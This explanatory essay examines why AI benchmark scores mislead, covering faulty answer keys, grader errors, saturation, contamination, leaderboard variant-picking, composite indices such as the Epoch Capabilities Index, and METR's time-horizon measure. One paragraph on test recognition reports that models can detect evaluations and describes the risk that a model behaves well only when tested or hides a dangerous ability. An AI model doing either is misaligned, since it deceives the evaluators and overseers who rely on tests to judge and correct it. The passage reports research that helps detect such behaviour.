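Vendrow and colleagues gave 300 questions from GSM8K to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 as ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise faulty, and corrected the answer to one more. One faulty problem gives the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty by the end. In total, 9% of the sample was faulty, more than the roughly 5% that the best models were getting wrong at the time, so the models must have given the expected answer to some questions that had no correct one.

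Errors in the answer key don't explain all of the models' remaining mistakes. The team cleaned up samples from 15 old benchmarks in this way, and on most of them no model of early 2025 got everything right. The models were making real mistakes on easy problems, which had been hard to see among the faulty questions.

Inspecting thousands of questions by hand takes a lot of work. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics to choose which ones to check. If performance on the whole test depends on a single ability, stronger models should be more likely to get each question right, so a question that strong models miss and weak ones get right is suspicious. Item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together, makes this precise. Reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks, and 42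 of the 50 from GSM8K were faulty. Stanford HAI's report misreads this as a 42% error rate for GSM8K, although the 50 questions were chosen because they looked faulty. An earlier check of 997 GSM8K questions found bad wording or wrong answers in 88, or about 9%.

Harder benchmarks can have less accurate answer keys because fewer people can check them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Human reviewers then found more, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

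In the hardest tier, 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal. If each of those errors made the stored answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on this tier three months after the correction, so comparing its score with one from before June 2026 would mix the model's progress with repairs to the test.

Errors can also push scores up. SWE-bench Pro is a programming benchmark in which a model changes real software and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision found 200 of them broken, while experienced engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Some hidden tests were so strict that they rejected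 working code, but others checked so little that they accepted incomplete fixes. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% were sound, at least 10% of all the tasks were both broken and passed.

### Prompts and graders

Testers present the same benchmark questions in different ways. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, a large evaluation project at Stanford. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, where models had to write an answer in exactly the right form, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included example answers and theirs did not. Only three models appeared in both datasets, so these correlations are rough.

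A model's score also depends on the tools and computing power it can use. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives an example from early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, while the same model scored 11% in Epoch AI's own set-up. Epoch AI's current procedure lets a model run Python and use up to a million tokens on each problem, so its FrontierMath scores measure how well a model does with those tools and that budget.

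Grading is another source of error. Truong and colleagues found that the automatic grader rejected "$7.00" as the answer to Peter's shopping problem because it accepted only "$7", and that it treated "3 PM" and "15:00" as different answers. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions had some fault, and all but about two of those faults were in the grading. These mistakes affect some models more than others, because some usually write the decimals. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top after it.

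An AI grader can recognise that $7.00 is $7, and it can also mark essays and conversations, which exact matching can't. In Bean and colleagues' review, 17.1% of benchmarks used an AI grader for at least some answers. But a shared grading method can make different benchmarks look alike. When Desai and colleagues tried to predict which pairs of benchmarks would rank models similarly, knowing whether both used an AI grader helped more than knowing whether both were described as measuring the same concept. The graders' preferences may be responsible, or these benchmarks may all ask for longer written answers, which some models are better at. The study can't separate the two explanations.

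### Publishing the answer to every question

Pairing two models, spotting a bad answer key and checking a grader all require results for individual questions. Testers produce these results whenever they run a benchmark, but they usually publish only the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that they routinely publish the questions, the test conditions, the model's answers and the marks. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive built to show that this is practical, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* is a smaller release of the same kind, with marks for 180 models on 21,905 questions.

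Researchers have already used the archive to find a problem in bAbI, an old test of deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. If the test measured only deduction, it shouldn't matter which animal is the answer. But when the researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, the groups closely matched the answers: "wolf" in one, "sheep" in another, and "mouse" and "cat" in a third. Models apparently relied partly on associations about which animals are frightening, which the average score doesn't show.

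One objection to publishing test questions is that they will end up in training data. According to the proposal, developers can only filter out questions they know about, and testers could hold some back or release them after a delay. This is reasonable for most benchmarks, though a delay is less useful when the questions need to stay secret for years. In that case, testers could at least publish right-or-wrong marks under anonymous question numbers, which would be enough for pairing but not for finding out why a question is bad.

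### What a flawed benchmark is good for

Benchmarks with serious faults can still provide good evidence of large changes. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Suppose about 30% of the tasks are broken and, as an extreme case, models went from failing all of those to passing all of them. That would explain 30 points of the 57-point gain, and the other 27 would have to come from sound tasks. Models may also have seen some of the solutions in training, which is a separate problem. Similarly, Digital Applied (2026) reports that after the FrontierMath corrections, scores rose for all models but their ranking stayed much the same.

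This defence fails when models' scores are close, as DeepSeek-R1's jump on GSM8K shows. The top models were only a few points apart, so an overly strict grader could change their order. A benchmark with 9% bad questions can distinguish a model that scores 40% from one that scores 80%, but it is little use for choosing between models that score 94% and 96%.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) raise the more basic objection that a popular benchmark determines what the field treats as progress. Topping the leaderboard brings citations, customers and public trust, so researchers work towards it. As competing gets more expensive, the rewards go increasingly to rich companies, which can also influence which benchmarks become popular. Smaller labs must chase the same scores or risk being ignored, and work on less widely used languages gets little attention.

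Branford and Kraft see four of the five "faces of oppression" described by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young here. Many researchers' efforts mostly benefit a few companies (exploitation), some groups are shut out (marginalisation), participants have little say over the rules (powerlessness), and one culture's standards are treated as neutral (cultural imperialism). They call the injustice avoidable because the large companies have the power to change the system.

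They overstate the case against the measurements themselves. Citing Bean and colleagues' review, they write that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". But the review counted papers that offered no such evidence, and a benchmark can be valid even if its paper offers none. Public benchmarks also let outsiders check companies' claims. Desai and colleagues could question BBQ, the industry's favourite bias test, because it is available to anyone.

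The argument about power holds even if benchmarks are accurate. A flawless test of mathematics in English would still draw effort towards that subject and language. Kraft and others found earlier that several of 20 question-answering benchmarks over-represented men and Western places. A developer who trains for such tests has little reason to pay for better data about other places.

Branford and Kraft want evaluations that are local, specific to a use and regularly repeated, with the people affected helping to decide what counts as a good result. A hospital in Nairobi would learn much more from such a test than from GSM8K, but the test would be expensive, and its results would be hard to compare with those from a hospital in Oslo.

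## Why benchmark scores stop tracking ability

A benchmark can work well when it comes out and mislead people two years later, even if its questions stay the same. Models may improve until the test is too easy, which makes them look more alike than they are. Scores usually make models look better than they are if the models learned the answers during training, or if companies trained them for the test or tried many versions and published only the best result.

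### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, shows how much saturation can hide differences between models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the launch post for a coding model, gives seven models' scores on an older and a newer version of the benchmark.

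| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

The top six are within 4.5 points of each other on version 2.1, but their scores on version 4 span almost 38 points. SWE-2, which ranks first on version 2.1, gets less than half of GPT-6 Astra's score on version 4.

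In the simplest version of item response theory, a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

When a model's ability $\theta$ equals the questions' difficulty $b$, one extra unit of ability raises its expected score from 50% to 73%. If the model is already four units above the questions, the same improvement raises its score from 98.2% to 99.3%, or about six more correct answers on a test of 500 questions. Errors in the answer key also lower the highest score a model can realistically reach, so a benchmark can saturate at 90% or 95%.

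Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be a test that would last. Subject experts around the world contributed 2,500 difficult academic questions, and the best models scored below 10% when it came out in January 2025. By June 2026, a table in R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them. A later list from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that measures scores itself, puts Claude Fable 5 first at 55.5% (*All evaluations*). Fable 5 is the public version of the same underlying model, and the older Opus 4.8 served as a fallback in this test. The firm has since moved the exam to its "legacy" list and replaced it with HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions.

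The hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated faster. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it in early 2026 and Fable 5 later scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Some of the rise may be due to Epoch AI's repairs to the problems.

When the top models all score close to 100%, researchers usually write harder questions, but a stricter scoring rule can also separate the models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer all four prompts in a group of similar ones correctly and consistently, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, so the spread grew from 2 points to 12 on the same questions.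 Some of the drop in scores is arithmetic, since four independent tries at 97% all succeed only 89% of the time.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers take much of that data from the public web, where benchmark questions also appear, so contamination can easily happen by accident. A model may then reproduce an answer from that data without being able to solve a similar problem.

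Researchers can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower on them, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate the original GSM8K questions. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Changing the names and numbers in old questions takes less work, but it can also change the difficulty (17 × 23 is harder than 10 × 20), so testers should check that people find both versions equally hard.

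Another method is to ask a model to recite the test. Success almost certainly means it has seen the material, but failure proves little, because a model can learn something useful from a solution without being able to quote it.

Benchmark designers can put their files behind a password or include a "canary string", unusual text that developers can search for when they filter training data. The string works only if developers do the filtering. Agents with internet access can also find answers during the test. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, it cuts off the network and deletes each software project's later history, which contains the human solution.

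### Publishing the best of many results

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. If models A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that A wins is roughly

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

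*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model before publishing one score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Each variant's score is its true level plus some luck, so the highest-scoring variant has usually had good luck. If a company enters ten identical copies of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high. With 27 copies, it will be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

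LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It had published its testing policy in March 2024, and any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for. The two copies' error ranges overlapped, so the difference in their scores was noise. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but LMArena pointed out that this figure depended on how much variation they assumed. LMArena estimated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in.

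LMArena has the better case on the size of the effect. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Overlapping error ranges are a weak defence, since a company that picks its best score is exploiting noise. New votes do correct for luck, but not for real differences between variants. A company that tries 27 different models will find the one that Arena voters like most, and that model will keep its high score.

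LMArena considers this a good thing because it helps companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the company releases that same model and if voters want what other users want, but neither was safe to assume with Llama 4. Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters, and LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Willison complained that LMArena's first response to the paper ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the losing scores.

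If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the resulting score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to limit private variants and publish every score permanently. Publishing every score seems the better remedy, because readers could then see how many attempts a high score took.

### Training for the test, and recognising it

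Goodhart's law applies even when nobody leaks a question or hides a score, because developers can train a model on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on the same budget, varying the share of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the Arena itself. Still, a model can improve much more on one kind of test than on others, which is why testers compare scores across different formats.

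Models can also recognise that they are in a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. Newer models are probably better at this.

Recognising a test does little to distort a model's mathematics score, because it doesn't make the problems easier. It matters much more in safety testing, where a model might behave well only when it detects a test, or hide a dangerous ability. Researchers look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, but this can miss cases because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. They also compare its behaviour in realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same situation.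 Tests built from real tasks are harder to recognise, but those tasks are often public, which makes contamination more likely.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the problem itself. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair tasks, so OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks and kept 500 for the Verified version, released in August 2024.

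The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% in about August 2025 to 80.9% six months later, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5 reached 95.5% by June 2026. On September 1, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and the next two models at 96.4% and 96.2%. First and third place were four tasks apart, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. These scores come from different set-ups, which can affect results a lot. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that its own results improved significantly when it upgraded its software and limits in February 2026.

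That same month, OpenAI published an audit of whether the models or the tasks were at fault for the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many hidden tests required details that the task description never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution with any other name failed. In another, the tests checked three separate fixes, but the description covered only one.

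OpenAI also had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All of the models could reproduce details of some task descriptions or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's fix when given only its ID. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning used knowledge of the software's later release notes to supply a parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI concluded that scores increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

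Later scores make the problem look worse. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible to pass fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. We can't tell from the score alone whether it remembered the missing details, worked them out from the surrounding code, or passed because some tasks were less faulty than the reviewers thought.

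Even when an AI passes the tests without cheating, its code may not be good. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed AI solutions that had passed the tests and would have rejected roughly half. The maintainers came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the exact share is uncertain.

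### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierCode

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation too because of the broken tasks.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, proposed instead grading whether a maintainer would merge the change (accept it into the project). Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro but only 29.3% on the first FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. The tasks also differ, so code quality does not explain the whole gap.

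Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current version of the FrontierCode benchmark. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The instructions leave things out, as real requests do. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, a good agent should fix both. Tests and an AI judge mark the change against a weighted list of criteria, and a change that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 45.5%, and the following month Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

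Eight models have scores on both this version and the previous one, FrontierCode 1.1. Their scores ranged from 43.9% to 54.6% on the old version and from 17.7% to 45.5% on the new one. Cognition owns the benchmark and sells one of the models, SWE-2. That model fell from third place to sixth, which is mildly reassuring that the benchmark doesn't favor it. SWE-2 also did worse on the newer version of Terminal-Bench. Its training may have suited the older tests, or it may be weaker on harder tasks.

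### What the remedies cost

FrontierCode 2.0's tasks are private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them. Researchers could audit GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified because they could read the questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info". When a model runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there, so they are not completely secret.

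Keeping a test secret does not prevent saturation either. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles with a private test for an annual competition, and the winning entries can run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score still rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

Harder tasks make models' scores differ again, but they are expensive, so benchmarks have fewer of them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 132 tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, or more than 5,000 hours of expert work at 40 hours each. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66. With 66 tasks, a score near 50% has a 95% interval of about 12 points either way, so the 2-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 is very weak evidence that either model is better. Repeating each task reduces the effect of luck in individual runs but doesn't make the 66 tasks more representative.

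Regularly updating or replacing benchmarks deals with both saturation and contamination for a while, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. FrontierCode went from its first version to 2.0 in under five months, and Artificial Analysis now lists 14 legacy tests. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on one version of FrontierCode and 45.5% on the next, so anyone who missed the version change might think the model had got worse.

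Running the same models on both versions, as Cognition did, helps connect the two sets of scores but doesn't give a simple conversion between them. SWE-2 lost 26 points between versions, while Grok 4.7, which started 2.4 points lower, lost 19. Testers can keep an old benchmark for models well below its ceiling and use a new one for the leading models, as long as they don't join the two sets of scores into a single line.

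## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a single benchmark can't show how much AI has improved over five years. GPT-2 (2019) and its much weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, and the leading models of 2025 would all score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reading. To measure a long trend, researchers have to link old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on both.

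### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to compare people who sat different exams. A fuller version of the earlier saturation formula also gives each question a slope. The probability that test-taker $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is then

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the ability, $b_j$ the difficulty and $a_j$ the slope. A question with a steep slope sharply separates test-takers just below its difficulty from those just above it. With a slope near zero, strong and weak test-takers do about equally well, so the question reveals little about either.

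A computer starts with a table of right and wrong answers and searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce it, so nobody has to decide beforehand which questions are hard. Ability and difficulty are defined in terms of each other, since a model counts as able if it answers hard questions and a question counts as hard if able models fail it. Both can still be estimated because there are far more results than unknowns. If 100 models answer 500 questions, they produce 50,000 results, from which the computer has to estimate only 1,100 numbers (100 abilities, 500 difficulties and 500 slopes).

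### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Testers often publish only averages, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied almost the same formula to whole benchmarks:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

Here $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope. On a benchmark with $\alpha = 1$ and $D = 2$, a model with ability 1 should score $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%, a model with ability 2 should score $\sigma(0)$, or 50%, and a model with ability 3 should score $\sigma(1)$, or 73%.

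Overlapping results can place two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model X was tested only on an old benchmark, model Z only on a new one, and model Y on both. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both slopes are known to be 1.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
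| Z | not tested | 73% | 4 |

If we set X's ability at 0, its score of 50% on the old benchmark puts that benchmark's difficulty at 0. Y's 88% on the same benchmark puts Y's ability at 2. Y gets only 27% on the new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty must be 3. Z's 73% on it then puts Z's ability at 4. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 98% for Z on the old benchmark and 5% for X on the new one. Running those tests would show whether the predictions are right.

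In the real calculation, the slopes are unknown and there is far more data. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with three or fewer scores. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would change none of the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a unit is arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande at zero. In the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability than 130, just as 30°C isn't 50% hotter than 20°C.

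Google DeepMind paid for the paper and employs two of its five authors, but Epoch AI owns the index. The index covered 41 benchmarks in June 2026. Anthropic uses its own version to track its models.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI looked for a change in the rate of progress among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a new record, then fitted a line with one bend to their scores.

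| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the bend | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Progress very likely sped up, but the intervals are wide for both the size of the speed-up (nearly double) and its date (April). A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one because it is more flexible. After penalising that flexibility, Epoch AI still found that the bent line scored better in 80% or 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the penalty. Ho and colleagues had reported a similar speed-up of 1.95 times, using a cruder detection method. When they tested that method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it wrongly detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average.

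Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a stricter comparison by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checking how well each predicted later models' scores. On three of four measures (the index, METR's measure of task length and a set of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. Progress was steady on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools.

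The three measures that sped up draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning can rely on automatic checks. The evidence is much weaker for an equal speed-up in work that is harder to check.

In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the two periods and estimated a pace of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier models. This probably overstates the difference slightly. The earlier line starts at GPT-4, so it leaves out the jump that GPT-4 made, and it includes the following year, when the record rose by only 0.3 points.

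GPT-6 Astra then reached 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The best score is now 173, according to Epoch AI's model comparison page *GPT-5.2*. Extending the September trend to mid-November gives 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so 173 is high but not a clear break from the trend.

The calculation uses all the data at once, so adding new results can shift old scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in the September data and scores 152 now, although the model hasn't changed. The scores are also uncertain by about 3 points either way. In September, Fable 5 scored 162.5 and Opus 5 scored 161.6, too close to tell which was better.

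Estimates built on the index are even less certain. Ho and colleagues combined it with training compute to estimate how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Their central estimate was a sixfold reduction each year, but the range ran from no reduction to fiftyfold.

### What one number leaves out

A single measure of ability predicts most benchmark scores reasonably well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where a model has to identify the country in a photograph. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Greg Burnham found a second pattern in almost the same data and called it "Claudiness", meaning strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

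A model's abilities can be very uneven. A Google model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, yet in Stanford HAI's 2026 report the best model at reading analogue clocks was right only about half the time. A model can score high on the index despite such failures. If the index includes ten mathematics tests and no clock-reading test, being unable to read a clock doesn't lower a model's score.

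Separate scores for each subject show some of the unevenness. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. A company that chose a programming model from the overall ranking would have picked Astra, the weaker of the two. But subject scores need enough suitable tests. Epoch AI calculates one only if a model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the subject.

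Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles the weight of its questions in the overall score, because the formula treats the halves as separate benchmarks. Some scores come from developers, who may publish only the favorable ones, so Epoch AI adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train more specifically for benchmarks than other developers do. The index may therefore understate how far behind those models are.

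Other composite scores have the same problem. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* reproduces figures from version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where GPT-6 Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by 61.2 to 65.7. In a comparison from September, apparently on a newer version, the two tied at 53. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) left government and real estate out of their benchmark to concentrate on fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, which is a sensible choice for an investor but not for a city council.

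### Equal steps

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But the spacing comes from the logistic function. With a slope of 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% and a rise from 88% to 95% each count as one unit of ability. A function with a different shape could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but change the distances between them.

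The formula also assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Designers choose new tasks to suit current models, so a change in the kind of benchmark they write could look like a change in the pace of AI progress. Agreement between the index and other measures only partly rules this out, because those measures may have changed in the same way.

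A scale of test ability doesn't measure usefulness, even if it is perfectly linear. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's measure, so progress that looks linear on the index looks exponential on METR's measure. How much users benefit depends on the job. A program that pays invoices unattended may be worthless at 95% accuracy and valuable at 99.9%, while a program that solves 5% of open mathematics problems is already valuable if mathematicians can check its proofs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

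### The OECD's described levels

The OECD AI Capability Indicators, first published in June 2025, rate AI separately in nine areas instead of giving it a single total: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. Each area has five levels, and each level has a written description. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI matches the full human ability in that area. Experts read the available evidence and decide which description fits the best current systems.

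The first ratings put AI at level 3 for language and vision but level 2 for social interaction and problem solving. These ratings are more useful to an education minister than "166", because the levels describe what a system can do and the profile shows where it is weak. Expert judgement also lets the OECD rate abilities that have few good benchmarks.

The disadvantages are that experts can disagree about which description fits, and that five levels are too few to show yearly progress, since a system can improve a great deal without leaving level 3. The steps between levels also may not be equal in size. The ratings go out of date quickly too. The first set described systems from late 2024, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 36 points since then.

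### Performance against cost

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues objected in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (2018) that researchers reported performance without the resources used to achieve it. They wanted to count data, expert knowledge, human oversight, computing power and development time as well. A system then has a position on several axes, and progress can mean doing better or doing equally well with less. The systems that matter most form a frontier, where better performance requires more of at least one resource.

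Testing firms now publish some price data alongside scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at $3.26 a task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1. A chart of scores alone would show no progress between the two models, but a buyer could get the same score for less than half the price.

One model can also have several scores, depending on its effort setting. On a later version of the same index, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 43 at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest. Artificial Analysis also reports that the cost per task rises from $1.42 at the lowest setting to $6.24 at the highest, and the time from under 4 minutes to about 22.

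Fable 5.2 led the index in November with a score of 65, but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 a task. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) recommends it for jobs that can run overnight and suggests trying cheaper models first. The price is low for a task that saves a lawyer two hours, but far too high for sorting an email.

Time per attempt can mislead if models fail at different rates. In simulations of computer use, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of tasks, taking roughly 40 minutes per attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7%, taking roughly 75 minutes. If each failed attempt is repeated with the same chance of success, Astra takes about 55 minutes per completed task and Sol takes about 114. Both figures leave out the time a person spends finding out which attempts failed.

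## Measuring ability by the length of tasks

A score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index is hard to interpret because the index's units are arbitrary. METR instead measures ability in hours. An AI system's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and the chart of time horizons against release dates became probably the best-known picture of AI progress.

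### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it released in January 2026, has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. Each task has clear instructions and an automatic check that marks the result as pass or fail.

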